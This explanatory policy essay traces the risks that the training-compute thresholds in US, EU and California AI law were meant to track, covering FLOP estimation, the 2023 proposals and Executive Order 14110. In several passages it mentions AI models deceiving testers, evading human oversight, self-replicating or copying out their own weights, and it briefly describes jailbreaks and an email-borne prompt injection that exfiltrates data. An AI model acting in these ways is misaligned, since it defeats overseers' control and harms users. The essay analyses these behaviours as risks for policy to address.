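# Which risks the training-compute thresholds in US, EU and California AI law were meant to track

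## What a compute threshold is and how to tell what it was for

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies special duties to an AI model once the computation used to train it exceeds a set number of operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office, set the number at 10^26. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets it at 10^25. California's legislature chose 10^26 in both SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025.

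The number of operations is a proxy for something else that concerned lawmakers. That concern may have been models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, models that could escape their developers' control, or simply the government's ignorance of what companies were building.

Thresholds are common in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. American law treats banks with 250 billion dollars or more in assets as systemically important, and the EU's Digital Services Act singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The link between size and risk is fairly plain in these cases, since a bank that large can hurt many people if it fails. Training compute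 is linked to risk less directly, through several steps.

### Counting the operations

An AI model is a large collection of numbers called parameters. Training runs the model on data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time. Nearly all of this work is adding and multiplying numbers that have a fractional part. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

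That total is easy to confuse with the speed of a computer, which engineers express in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, as against how fast it was going. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the arithmetic for one widely used chip, Nvidia's A100. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week at full speed it gets through about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate 25,000 of these chips would need about two weeks to reach the European number and about five months to reach the American one. (Real runs take longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.)

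A developer can also estimate the total from the design of the model, without looking at the chips at all. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service whose main title happens to match Heim and Koessler's, explain where the usual formula comes from. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which costs about 2N operations. It then works backwards through the parameters to find how each should change, which costs about twice as much, 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for the whole training run

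C = 6ND.

For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data, C = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25. This is nine times the EU threshold and just under the American threshold of 10^26. Training on another four trillion tokens of similar text would push the model over the American threshold, but probably wouldn't change the kind of danger it poses.

The formula is rough but fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10^25, and a more careful calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues warn that N should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network. If the example model above used only a tenth of its parameters at a time, its total would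 fall to 9 × 10^24, below even the European threshold.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts either method and asks for an estimate within 30 per cent. For the example model, that means anything from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. This whole range is above the EU threshold, but the American threshold falls inside it. The thresholds mark orders of magnitude, so whether a model lands slightly above or below one means little.

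People also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run over general data, because the research linking compute to performance concerns that stage and fine-tuning (later, smaller rounds of training for particular purposes) usually adds only about one per cent. The AI Act covers more, and one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mentions fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the operations used to generate all 100. It need not count safety tests or experiments that only informed its engineers.

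### From compute to capability to risk

Scaling laws gave lawmakers a reason to care about training compute. These are patterns researchers have measured, in which a model's error in predicting text it has not seen falls fairly smoothly as developers increase training compute, along with parameters and data. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which the larger training runs reach lower error. A model that predicts text better also tends to do better on tasks such as exams and programming problems, so more compute has tended to mean more capability.

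Prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but performance on a particular task may stay near zero and then jump. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose early versions could hardly add or multiply until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability grows steadily. This disagreement may matter little to a regulator if what counts is whether the model can do a dangerous task exactly right. Erben and colleagues write that compute gives some guide to average performance over many tasks but doesn't reliably predict performance on any single one.

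A model's risk depends on more than its capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A model that can find holes in software may help attackers more than defenders, or the other way round. The damage depends on how many people want to attack, how able they are, and how well hospitals and banks have prepared, none of which is a property of the model. Compute is linked to risk through prediction error and then capability, and each link is imperfect. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". A later section examines how crude it is for biological attacks, cyber attacks and loss of control.

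Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold that people often confuse in public discussion. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do in tests. A risk threshold would limit the risk of harm directly, for example by requiring that a system not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyber attack by more than a set number of percentage points. A risk threshold would be preferable in principle, but nobody can yet estimate such chances reliably, so regulators use cruder measures.

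### Why use such a crude measure?

Heim and Koessler argue that laws should use compute as an *initial filter*, an easy first test after which only the few models it picks out get a closer look. American environmental regulators similarly carry out a full ecological assessment only where a contaminant exceeds some concentration.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can estimate training compute from its plans before the run begins, and because these runs are so expensive, it has good reason to estimate carefully. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A legislature therefore cannot use test results to trigger a duty that applies during training, such as guarding the half-finished model against theft. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the more general point that it is hard to oblige anyone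 to act before the quantity that triggers the obligation can be known.

Compute is also a single number that is easy to measure and does not go out of date the way a benchmark does. It is fairly hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a test while keeping the ability the test was meant to find, but training the same model in the same way with less compute usually produces a weaker model.

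An outsider can also check the figure, at least in principle. A company that rents out computing power can see how much a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. The practice lags some way behind this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing American and European rules all rest on figures that developers report about themselves, and that no government has set up an independent technical means of verifying them. I would therefore

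 count this advantage at a discount.

Heim and Koessler's last argument concerns cost, which rises roughly in proportion to the amount of compute. They estimate that the computing for a training run costs about 7 million dollars at 10^25 operations and 70 million at 10^26. Actual costs are higher, because the estimates use a rather low rental price and leave out salaries and earlier experiments. University groups and most start-ups do not spend that much on one training run, so a threshold that high excludes them without a separate exemption.

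None of this justifies imposing heavy duties based on compute alone, as Heim and Koessler say explicitly. The cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. A company whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should then determine which safeguards the company must keep. *Beyond Training* (2026) still accepts compute as a useful pre-screen of this kind, but points out that every current regime counts training operations and none imposes duties based on the operations a model performs in use.

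### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler describe three levels at which a compute threshold could be set. They wrote in mid-2024, when training the largest known models had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

| Placement | Range in mid-2024 | What it catches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | Only models larger than any yet known | May miss risky models |
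| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | The most capable existing models and their successors | Puts duties on models that may prove harmless |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | Older and smaller models as well | Greatest burden on companies and regulators |

Where a regulator sets the threshold relative to the frontier partly reveals what it believed. According to Heim and Koessler, a threshold above the frontier makes sense if the regulator thinks that no current model has worrying abilities, even after fine-tuning, and wants to be ready for the first one that might. A threshold at the frontier makes sense if the regulator already sees warning signs, or does not want to rely on companies' word that there are none. A threshold below the frontier gives a wide margin of safety but imposes a heavy burden. They place the executive order's threshold above the frontier and the AI Act's at the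 frontier.

However, a threshold's position relative to existing models changes over time. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, frontier training compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold set above every existing model can soon be below many models. To work out what lawmakers meant by a threshold, one has to compare it with the models that existed when they chose it.

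### What a threshold might be for

The first candidate purpose is to prevent misuse, meaning harm that people do deliberately with a model's help. Koessler and colleagues give the examples of criminals who get more done with an AI system's help and terrorists who acquire a biological weapon because of it. A threshold with this purpose should cover models that can provide particular knowledge or perform particular tasks.

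Loss of control is a different risk, which Koessler and colleagues call more speculative. In this case the model itself acts against the intentions of its developers or users, or evades their oversight, so harm can occur without anyone intending it. The relevant abilities are also different, and include deceiving testers and copying itself to another machine. The remedies differ too, because screening customers may stop a would-be poisoner but does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

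The third candidate is visibility, meaning government knowledge of who is training which models, what the test results are, and what security is in place. Visibility is not itself a harm, but a government may want it because it fears misuse or loss of control, or because it does not yet know which risks to fear. Heim and Koessler treat visibility as one of the two main purposes of a compute threshold, along with making companies examine their own models closely.

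Heim and Koessler also mention a fourth concern, that people rely more heavily on more capable models, so ordinary failures, such as biased answers, affect more people. This concern matters most for the EU law because its idea of systemic risk is broad.

A legislature might also set a high threshold to spare small firms, but this isn't a risk for the threshold to track, and the legislature could pursue that aim without mentioning compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests limits on staff or revenue for sparing small firms, and test results for discouraging misuse. According to the same report, lawmakers have in practice used compute for a mixture of capability, misuse and wider harm, so we can infer very little about a law's purpose from the fact that it counts operations.

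### Evidence of purpose

Five kinds of evidence can help narrow down which risks a threshold was meant to track, and all five are available for each law. The most direct is the law's own definition of harm. If a statute lists biological weapons but not models evading oversight, that is a strong sign that its drafters were concerned with weapons. A list that includes both suggests that they meant to cover both.

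The duties a law imposes are the next evidence of its purpose, because a legislature may name a danger in its definitions and then do little about it. A duty only to report gives regulators information. A duty to be able to shut a model down makes most sense as a protection against loss of control, though it would also stop some misuse. Other duties could address more than one risk. Protecting a model's parameters from theft looks like a measure against spies and criminals, but the European Commission's guidelines also count a model copying out its own parameters as a serious security breach.

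Comparing a threshold with the compute used to train models at the time shows whether lawmakers were aiming at existing systems or ones they expected. The rule for changing the threshold is also evidence of its purpose. Erben and colleagues ask whether a threshold is meant to catch each new largest model and learn what is coming, or to catch every model that reaches a fixed level of ability. A threshold that follows the largest training runs suits the first aim, but the second calls for following the compute needed to reach that ability, which can mean changing the number in the opposite direction.

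The last source is what the drafters said in speeches, letters and interviews. Sometimes this is the only evidence of why they picked one number over another. But it is imperfect, because a sponsor trying to win over start-ups is likely to emphasize the firms the bill leaves out, and legislators may vote for the same clause for different reasons.

This evidence shows the stated purpose of a law more than the private motives behind it. The text records what enough people were willing to agree to in public, but not who privately worried about rogue machines and settled for a clause on cyber attacks, or who wanted a lower number and lost. Even Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's own research service, say only that the EU's figure was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. A law's definitions and duties are therefore better evidence of what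 it was supposed to do than anyone's account of them. The reasons for the exact number are harder to recover, and some of the answers will be guesses.

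## The 2023 proposals that came before the laws

Before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, several groups had proposed special rules for the largest AI models. Most set no numerical threshold, and the groups disagreed about what the danger was.

### A line drawn at GPT-4

The earliest of these proposals was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published on 22 March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most advanced language model, about a week earlier. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 31,000 people signed it. The letter warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, and "nonhuman minds"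 that might outsmart and replace people, with the loss of control of civilization as the worst case. It did not mention terrorists or hackers using a model to build weapons or attack computers.

The institute drew its line at a particular model and left "more powerful" undefined. The letter mentioned compute in two other places. The institute quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows, and said that point had arrived. It also wanted new regulators to track "large pools of computational capability", which sounds more like monitoring data centres than counting operations in a training run. *Policymaking In The Pause*, the institute's follow-up brief of 12 April, has a chapter on regulating organizations' access to computing power.

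### OpenAI's second-best option

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a compute threshold before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, when Senator Jon Ossoff asked him how a law should define what it regulates. Altman replied that the easiest way, though he wasn't sure it was the best, would be to require a licence above some amount of compute (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He said the amount would have to change and could go up or down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred capability thresholds, which he thought were harder to define but more accurate. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman suggested a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

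Biological agents are a misuse worry. But when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, Altman's example of a safety test was whether a model could replicate itself and escape "into the wild", which is a loss-of-control risk. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day did not need a licensing agency, but that he wanted one as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), proposes licensing or registration above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" and does not propose compute as the trigger.

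Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, objected to regulating models as such. She wanted different rules for different uses, with the strictest for those that put people at most risk. Under that approach, the amount of compute used to train a model hardly matters. Hirono was doubtful, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she could not see how rules based on use could separate the two. The disagreement bears on compute thresholds, which only make sense if there is some reason to regulate a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

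OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with two colleagues six days after the hearing, proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would cover any project above a certain "capability (or resources like compute) threshold", for which they gave no number, and it could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They wanted it to focus on existential risk from superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than even AGI, and to leave lesser questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits, because they thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. They favoured compute partly because tracking compute and energy use gave "some hope" that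 such a scheme could work.

Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues wanted a threshold mainly to keep governments informed. Their *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* suggested that Britain make companies report training runs above a very high threshold, and possibly require a licence for them later. The full submission, which GovAI (2023) published, says that reporting could give the government oversight and knowledge of particularly high-stakes AI development. The group also wanted companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, much as banks do.

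### The argument for acting before release

Three of the five people who signed that submission also helped write the most detailed proposal of the year. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that governments should regulate the most capable models before their developers release them. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers. Not all of them endorsed every claim, according to a note on its first page.

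Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.) They give four examples of such abilities:

- helping a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon;
- producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, with hardly any instruction;
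- attacking computer systems in ways that could cause catastrophic harm;
- evading human control through deception.

The definition covered misuse, loss of control and disinformation from the start, but not narrow models. The paper mentions a drug-discovery system that researchers used to identify more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such a system better, since the developer of a model built to find poisons presumably knows its purpose.

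Anderljung and colleagues begin their case for early regulation with the difficulty of knowing what a model can do. Some abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi or unscrambling words, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Other researchers attribute these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues reply that a smoother score helps with prediction only if one knows in advance which smooth score to watch, and usually nobody does. Testing cannot reveal every ability either, because a general model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could check.

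Users often discover more of a model's abilities after its release. They found that language models solve problems better if asked to reason step by step, and that a model with a calculator and a search engine can do things it cannot do alone. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user discovered that a particular nonsense string made it malfunction. More worryingly, a model might behave differently in use than in tests.

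The next difficulty is making a released model safe. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send the owner's private data to a stranger. Even a perfectly obedient model could be misused, because the same ability can be harmless or harmful depending on who is using it. For example, a model that writes good advertising copy for a company can also write propaganda. Developers also cannot design safeguards against abilities they have not discovered.

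Finally, models spread beyond their developers. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, rivals commonly reproduce a new result within a year or two, and thieves may steal a model. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave access only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the parameters on several websites. A Stanford group then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to try to recreate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their examples of spread may not be typical and that some were benign.

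Together, these difficulties mean that a dangerous ability may go unnoticed, get past the safeguards and then pass to people whom no regulator can reach. Their answer to Montgomery's approach is that a rule that starts to apply when a hospital or power company installs a model comes too late if a criminal already has a copy. They therefore want to require risk assessments and outside testing before release, and to use the results to decide whether and how the developer may release the model.

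The proposals also extend the argument to development. A thief can steal a model before its developer releases it, and developers should try to predict a large model's abilities before they begin to train it. A developer who has to guard against theft and make these predictions must know in advance that the law covers the planned model. The proposals therefore use training compute, which developers can work out from their plans.

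The spread of models seems to me the strongest part of this case, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It most directly supports early rules against misuse. A model that evades its developers' control could do harm without spreading, so for that risk the paper relies more on the difficulty of testing and controlling models. The first step is also in some tension with the conclusion, because if nobody can predict which ability will appear at which scale, no number of operations can mark the point where danger begins. Anderljung and colleagues more or less accept this. They wrote that there was no rigorous way to tell beforehand whether a planned model would be dangerous, so a threshold could only pick out the models that might be.

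### The number in the appendix

In an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues suggest, as one simple approach, treating any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 operations, as potentially dangerous. They say they have no definite recommendation.

The 2023 proposals mostly give the familiar reasons for counting operations at all, such as that the measure is simple and linked to capability. They add that a developer that can afford so much compute can also afford to comply with the rules.

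They said less about the level itself. A footnote described 10^26 as perhaps more than any model had yet used. They also suggested exempting everything below it, at least at first, so that small companies and academics would not have to wonder whether the rules applied to them. They estimated that the compute for a run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more, compared with Heim and Koessler's later figure of $70 million. They did not think any existing general model was dangerous enough to count, but they thought it prudent to assume the next generation could be. A threshold of 10^26 would have caught roughly that next generation.

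None of these reasons ties the number to any of the four dangers. The appendix contains no estimate of how much compute a model needs before it can help with a pathogen, break into a power grid or deceive its testers. The number marked out models bigger than any so far, whatever dangers they might pose.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so models below a fixed threshold become more likely to be dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula linked to new models' test results, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They also noted that a developer could publish a model just below the threshold and someone else could train it past that point. They therefore proposed some minimal requirements for publishing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute.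 With their example threshold, those requirements would start at 10^24 or 10^25 operations.

They also considered defining the regulated group by comparison with the most capable models that had proved safe. This definition would adapt as evidence came in, but it is hard to apply. A new model may use less compute than a safe one and still be more dangerous because its developer found a better algorithm or better data. Some contributors wanted to avoid judging danger at the outset and preferred to regulate any attempt to exceed existing abilities. A law might identify such an attempt as training with more compute than any system already in use. The threshold would then rise with every new record, whereas it would fall under the inflation-style formula.

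### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July the White House announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* limits the promises that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of released models that a new one would have to surpass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) points out that the promises therefore applied only to the next generation of models.

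The line in the commitments' scope clause is nearly the one that the Future of Life Institute had drawn in March, when it wanted nobody to cross that line for six months. The commitments let companies cross it as long as they tested what they built, using their own staff, outsiders or both. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* lists the subjects of this testing as unintended use, societal risks and national security. These categories are too broad to tie the scope clause to any one danger.

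The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a think tank, welcomed the focus on frontier models and cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in support, noting that two of its own people had helped write the paper. It also warned that the clause excluded systems only as capable as GPT-4 from the promises, and seemed to exclude specialized systems too.

The clause is also hard to apply. A company planning a training run cannot be sure whether the result will be "overall more powerful" than GPT-4, and people may disagree about it afterwards. A threshold based on the number of training operations avoids both problems, but it measures something slightly different. The companies meant their promises to last only until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

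### How 10^26 reached the White House

Three months later Biden's order set its general threshold at 10^26, the figure in Anderljung and colleagues' appendix. The White House may have taken it from there, but it could also have chosen 10^26 independently as a round number just above the largest existing models. Heim and Koessler put even the largest models known in mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26, so 10^26 was the first power of ten above them all. The appendix figure also comes from the revised text of *Frontier AI Regulation*, dated 7 November 2023, eight days after Biden signed the order, so it may not have been in the July version.

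OpenAI, Google and Microsoft negotiated promises with the White House in the same month that people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft put their names to the paper. Ideas could easily have passed between the two groups, but that doesn't establish who suggested 10^26 to the officials drafting the order, or whether they needed anyone to suggest it. The order's definitions, and what officials said about the threshold's level, are better evidence of what they wanted it to do.

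## Executive Order 14110: one general trigger and three narrower ones

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave federal agencies instructions on fraud, discrimination, privacy, immigration, competition and much else, and hardly any of them depend on how much compute a model took to train. The order also addresses biased hiring and lost jobs, but it does not use compute to identify the models responsible. The compute thresholds are in section 4.2, in the part on safety and security. That section sets a general trigger of 10^26 operations and three narrower triggers, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, for foreigners who rent American computers to train large models, and for large computing clusters.

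### The dangers in the definition

Section 3(k) defines the *dual-use foundation model*. The term covers a model that learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting some parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

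- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The weapons and cyber examples are about misuse. The natural reading of the last example is loss of control, with a model deceiving the people who supervise it. "Permitting" could also cover a person who uses a model to hide something from an auditor, but "human control" would be an odd phrase for that. The list begins with "such as", so other similarly serious dangers could count too.

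The order's three examples all resemble abilities in a list of four in *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues. The order omits tailored disinformation and adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the weapons example. It addresses fake content separately, through work on labelling and detecting it.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards meant to keep users from its dangerous abilities, such as training it to refuse questions about pathogens. This rule makes sense if officials wanted to know what a model could do for someone who had stolen it or got around its refusals.

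The definition includes loss of control, but this risk plays only a small part in the rest of the order's security provisions. Biden's statement of principles lists the most pressing security risks as biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and other national security dangers. The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. Neither list includes evasion of human control. The order also set up separate programmes on CBRN weapons and on infrastructure and cyber defence.

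### A trigger that mentions none of them

The definition depends heavily on judgement, and a company cannot tell from a training plan whether the finished model will make it easier to build a weapon. Biden therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions under which companies would have to report. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. (Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers. Heim and Koessler prefer this broader count because developers may one day train models with other kinds of operation.)

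This interim rule contains nothing about weapons, hacking or deception, and it omits the definition's minimum number of parameters. Read literally, it required a company to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations even if it was harmless, but not a dangerous model trained with half that much compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) objects on roughly these grounds. It calls the threshold arbitrary and notes that all existing models fell below it, though some of the largest were already capable enough for harmful activities.

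The drafters had little else to base the trigger on. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, published in TIME two days after the signing, Henshall (2023) reports that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough. The 10^26 threshold therefore stood in for the whole definition, including all three of its example dangers.

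The rule for changing the threshold is only weak evidence of its purpose. The Secretary of Commerce had to update the conditions regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The choice of those officials suggests that the administration saw the threshold as a matter of national security. But the order did not specify whether the number should rise as models grew or fall as algorithms improved, and it did not require the new conditions to use compute.

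### What companies had to report

The duties applied to companies that were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to develop them, so the duties began before a model existed. Each company had to give the government information on three subjects and keep its reports current.

Executive Order 14110 required covered companies to report their current and planned training activity, including the physical and computer security that protected training runs from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and possessed each model's weights (the parameters that training produces) and how they protected them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so this information would help officials judge how easily a foreign government or criminal group could get a copy. Officials would also learn who held the most capable models.

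Finally, the company had to report how the model performed in red-team tests, along with whatever it had done to improve the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for American industry, was to write guidance on these tests within 270 days. Commerce had only 90 days to impose the reporting duty. For the six months or so in between, from late January to late July 2024, the order supplied its own list of subjects. A company had to include the results of any tests it had run on

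- lowering the barrier for groups other than states to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility of self-replication or propagation.

The list only partly matches the definition. It includes biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. The software item closely matches the definition's cyber example. Self-replication replaces deception as the loss-of-control item, and is close to the test that Altman had suggested to the Senate in May. The item on influencing events is hard to classify, because it could describe a model acting on its own through the tools it can access, or a person directing such a model against a power station or a stock market.

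The list of things companies had to report replaces deception with self-replication, which is easier to test. Because someone made that choice, it is less likely that a drafter added the loss-of-control example to the definition for effect and then forgot about it. Loss of control was therefore a real concern behind the threshold, even though more of the surrounding text is about misuse.

### Reporting, with no power to stop a model

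Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of red-team tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it set no pass mark. Even if a model failed every test, the section did not require the company to do more than report the results. It also did not require a licence to train such a model, permission to release it, or a waiting period.

Heim and Koessler point out that the order required companies to report on their testing and security, but not to run the tests or secure the weights. They think this still put strong pressure on companies to do both, since a firm that reported doing neither would look irresponsible. They approve of the arrangement, but would let a company relax its security once it had shown that its model was safe enough.

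People disagreed about what would happen after a bad report. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, said on television the day after the signing that the reports would let her department judge whether a company's precautions were enough, and that it planned to hold companies accountable. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Henshall that he expected the government to block a release or order the company to delete the model. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought that would stretch the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reporting duty. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the consequences "totally unclear".

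As Toner described the thinking behind the duty, a few companies were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and feared they might be dangerous, and the government was replying that it had to be better informed. That account, in which the purpose was visibility, fits the text better than Hammond's prediction does. The general trigger gave officials information about models that might be dangerous, and the definition shows which dangers they most wanted to know about.

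However, a president can do less by order than Congress can by statute, and Toner thought the administration had reached that limit. The lack of any restriction on training or release may reflect the view Biden's lawyers took of his authority more than his officials' preferences.

### Why 10^26

The order gives no reason for its threshold. The closest thing to an official explanation is a second-hand account of a briefing held before the order's release. Scharre, who attended, told Henshall that an administration official had said the threshold was set to exclude current models and would probably cover the next generation of the most advanced ones. Henshall does not name the official, and the White House did not answer his request for comment before the article appeared.

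Estimates from the time fit this account. Henshall cites one outside estimate that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, about a fifth of the threshold, and another that training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate, compute grows fivefold in about 14 months (2.3 doublings), so the largest models should have passed 10^26 around May 2024, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Scientific American likewise expected the rule to cover the next version of GPT. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also describes the threshold as designed for future developments.

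In the reported remark, the official was talking about which models the government would hear about, and did not claim that a model becomes able to help with a pathogen, or to deceive its testers, at 10^26 operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* criticizes the number as arbitrary, and as a measure of danger it does look arbitrary. But if Scharre remembered the briefing correctly, it was deliberately set just above the largest existing models.

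That position had a practical advantage, because no company had to file reports on a general-purpose product it was already selling. Blanchard noted that nearly all the companies the rule could affect were already working voluntarily with the government on safety, and he thought they were unlikely to challenge it in court. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists saw a risk that companies would aim for similar performance with slightly less compute, particularly if they feared that reporting would expose their trade secrets.

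The next generation of models took longer to cross the threshold than the trend implied. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports no known model above it in early 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that two models were above it by April, but President Trump had already revoked the order by then. So, as far as outsiders can tell, no finished general-purpose model crossed the threshold while the order was in force. Because companies had to report their plans, officials could still have learned of such models during preparation or training, months before outsiders could estimate their size.

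A fixed threshold would not have singled out frontier models for long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 45 and 148 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. The Secretary would have had to raise the threshold, probably more than once, to limit reports to the newest and least familiar models.

### A lower number for biology

The three narrower triggers differ from the general one in who had to report and how closely the text ties them to a danger.

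| Trigger | Condition | Who had to report | Danger named in the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | More than 10^26 operations | Companies | None |
| Biological | More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Companies | None, though the kind of data implies one |
| Foreign customers | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the conditions below | American cloud providers, under rules Commerce had to propose | Malicious cyber activity |
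| Clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with fast links | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses one | None |

Biologists write proteins, DNA and RNA as strings of letters. A model can learn from these strings much as a chatbot learns from text, and then predict how a protein will fold or propose one that does not exist in nature. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) explains that such models could speed up the development of vaccines and new materials, but could also help someone design a harmful molecule, such as a new variant of the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. Someone would still have to make and test the molecule before it could hurt anyone.

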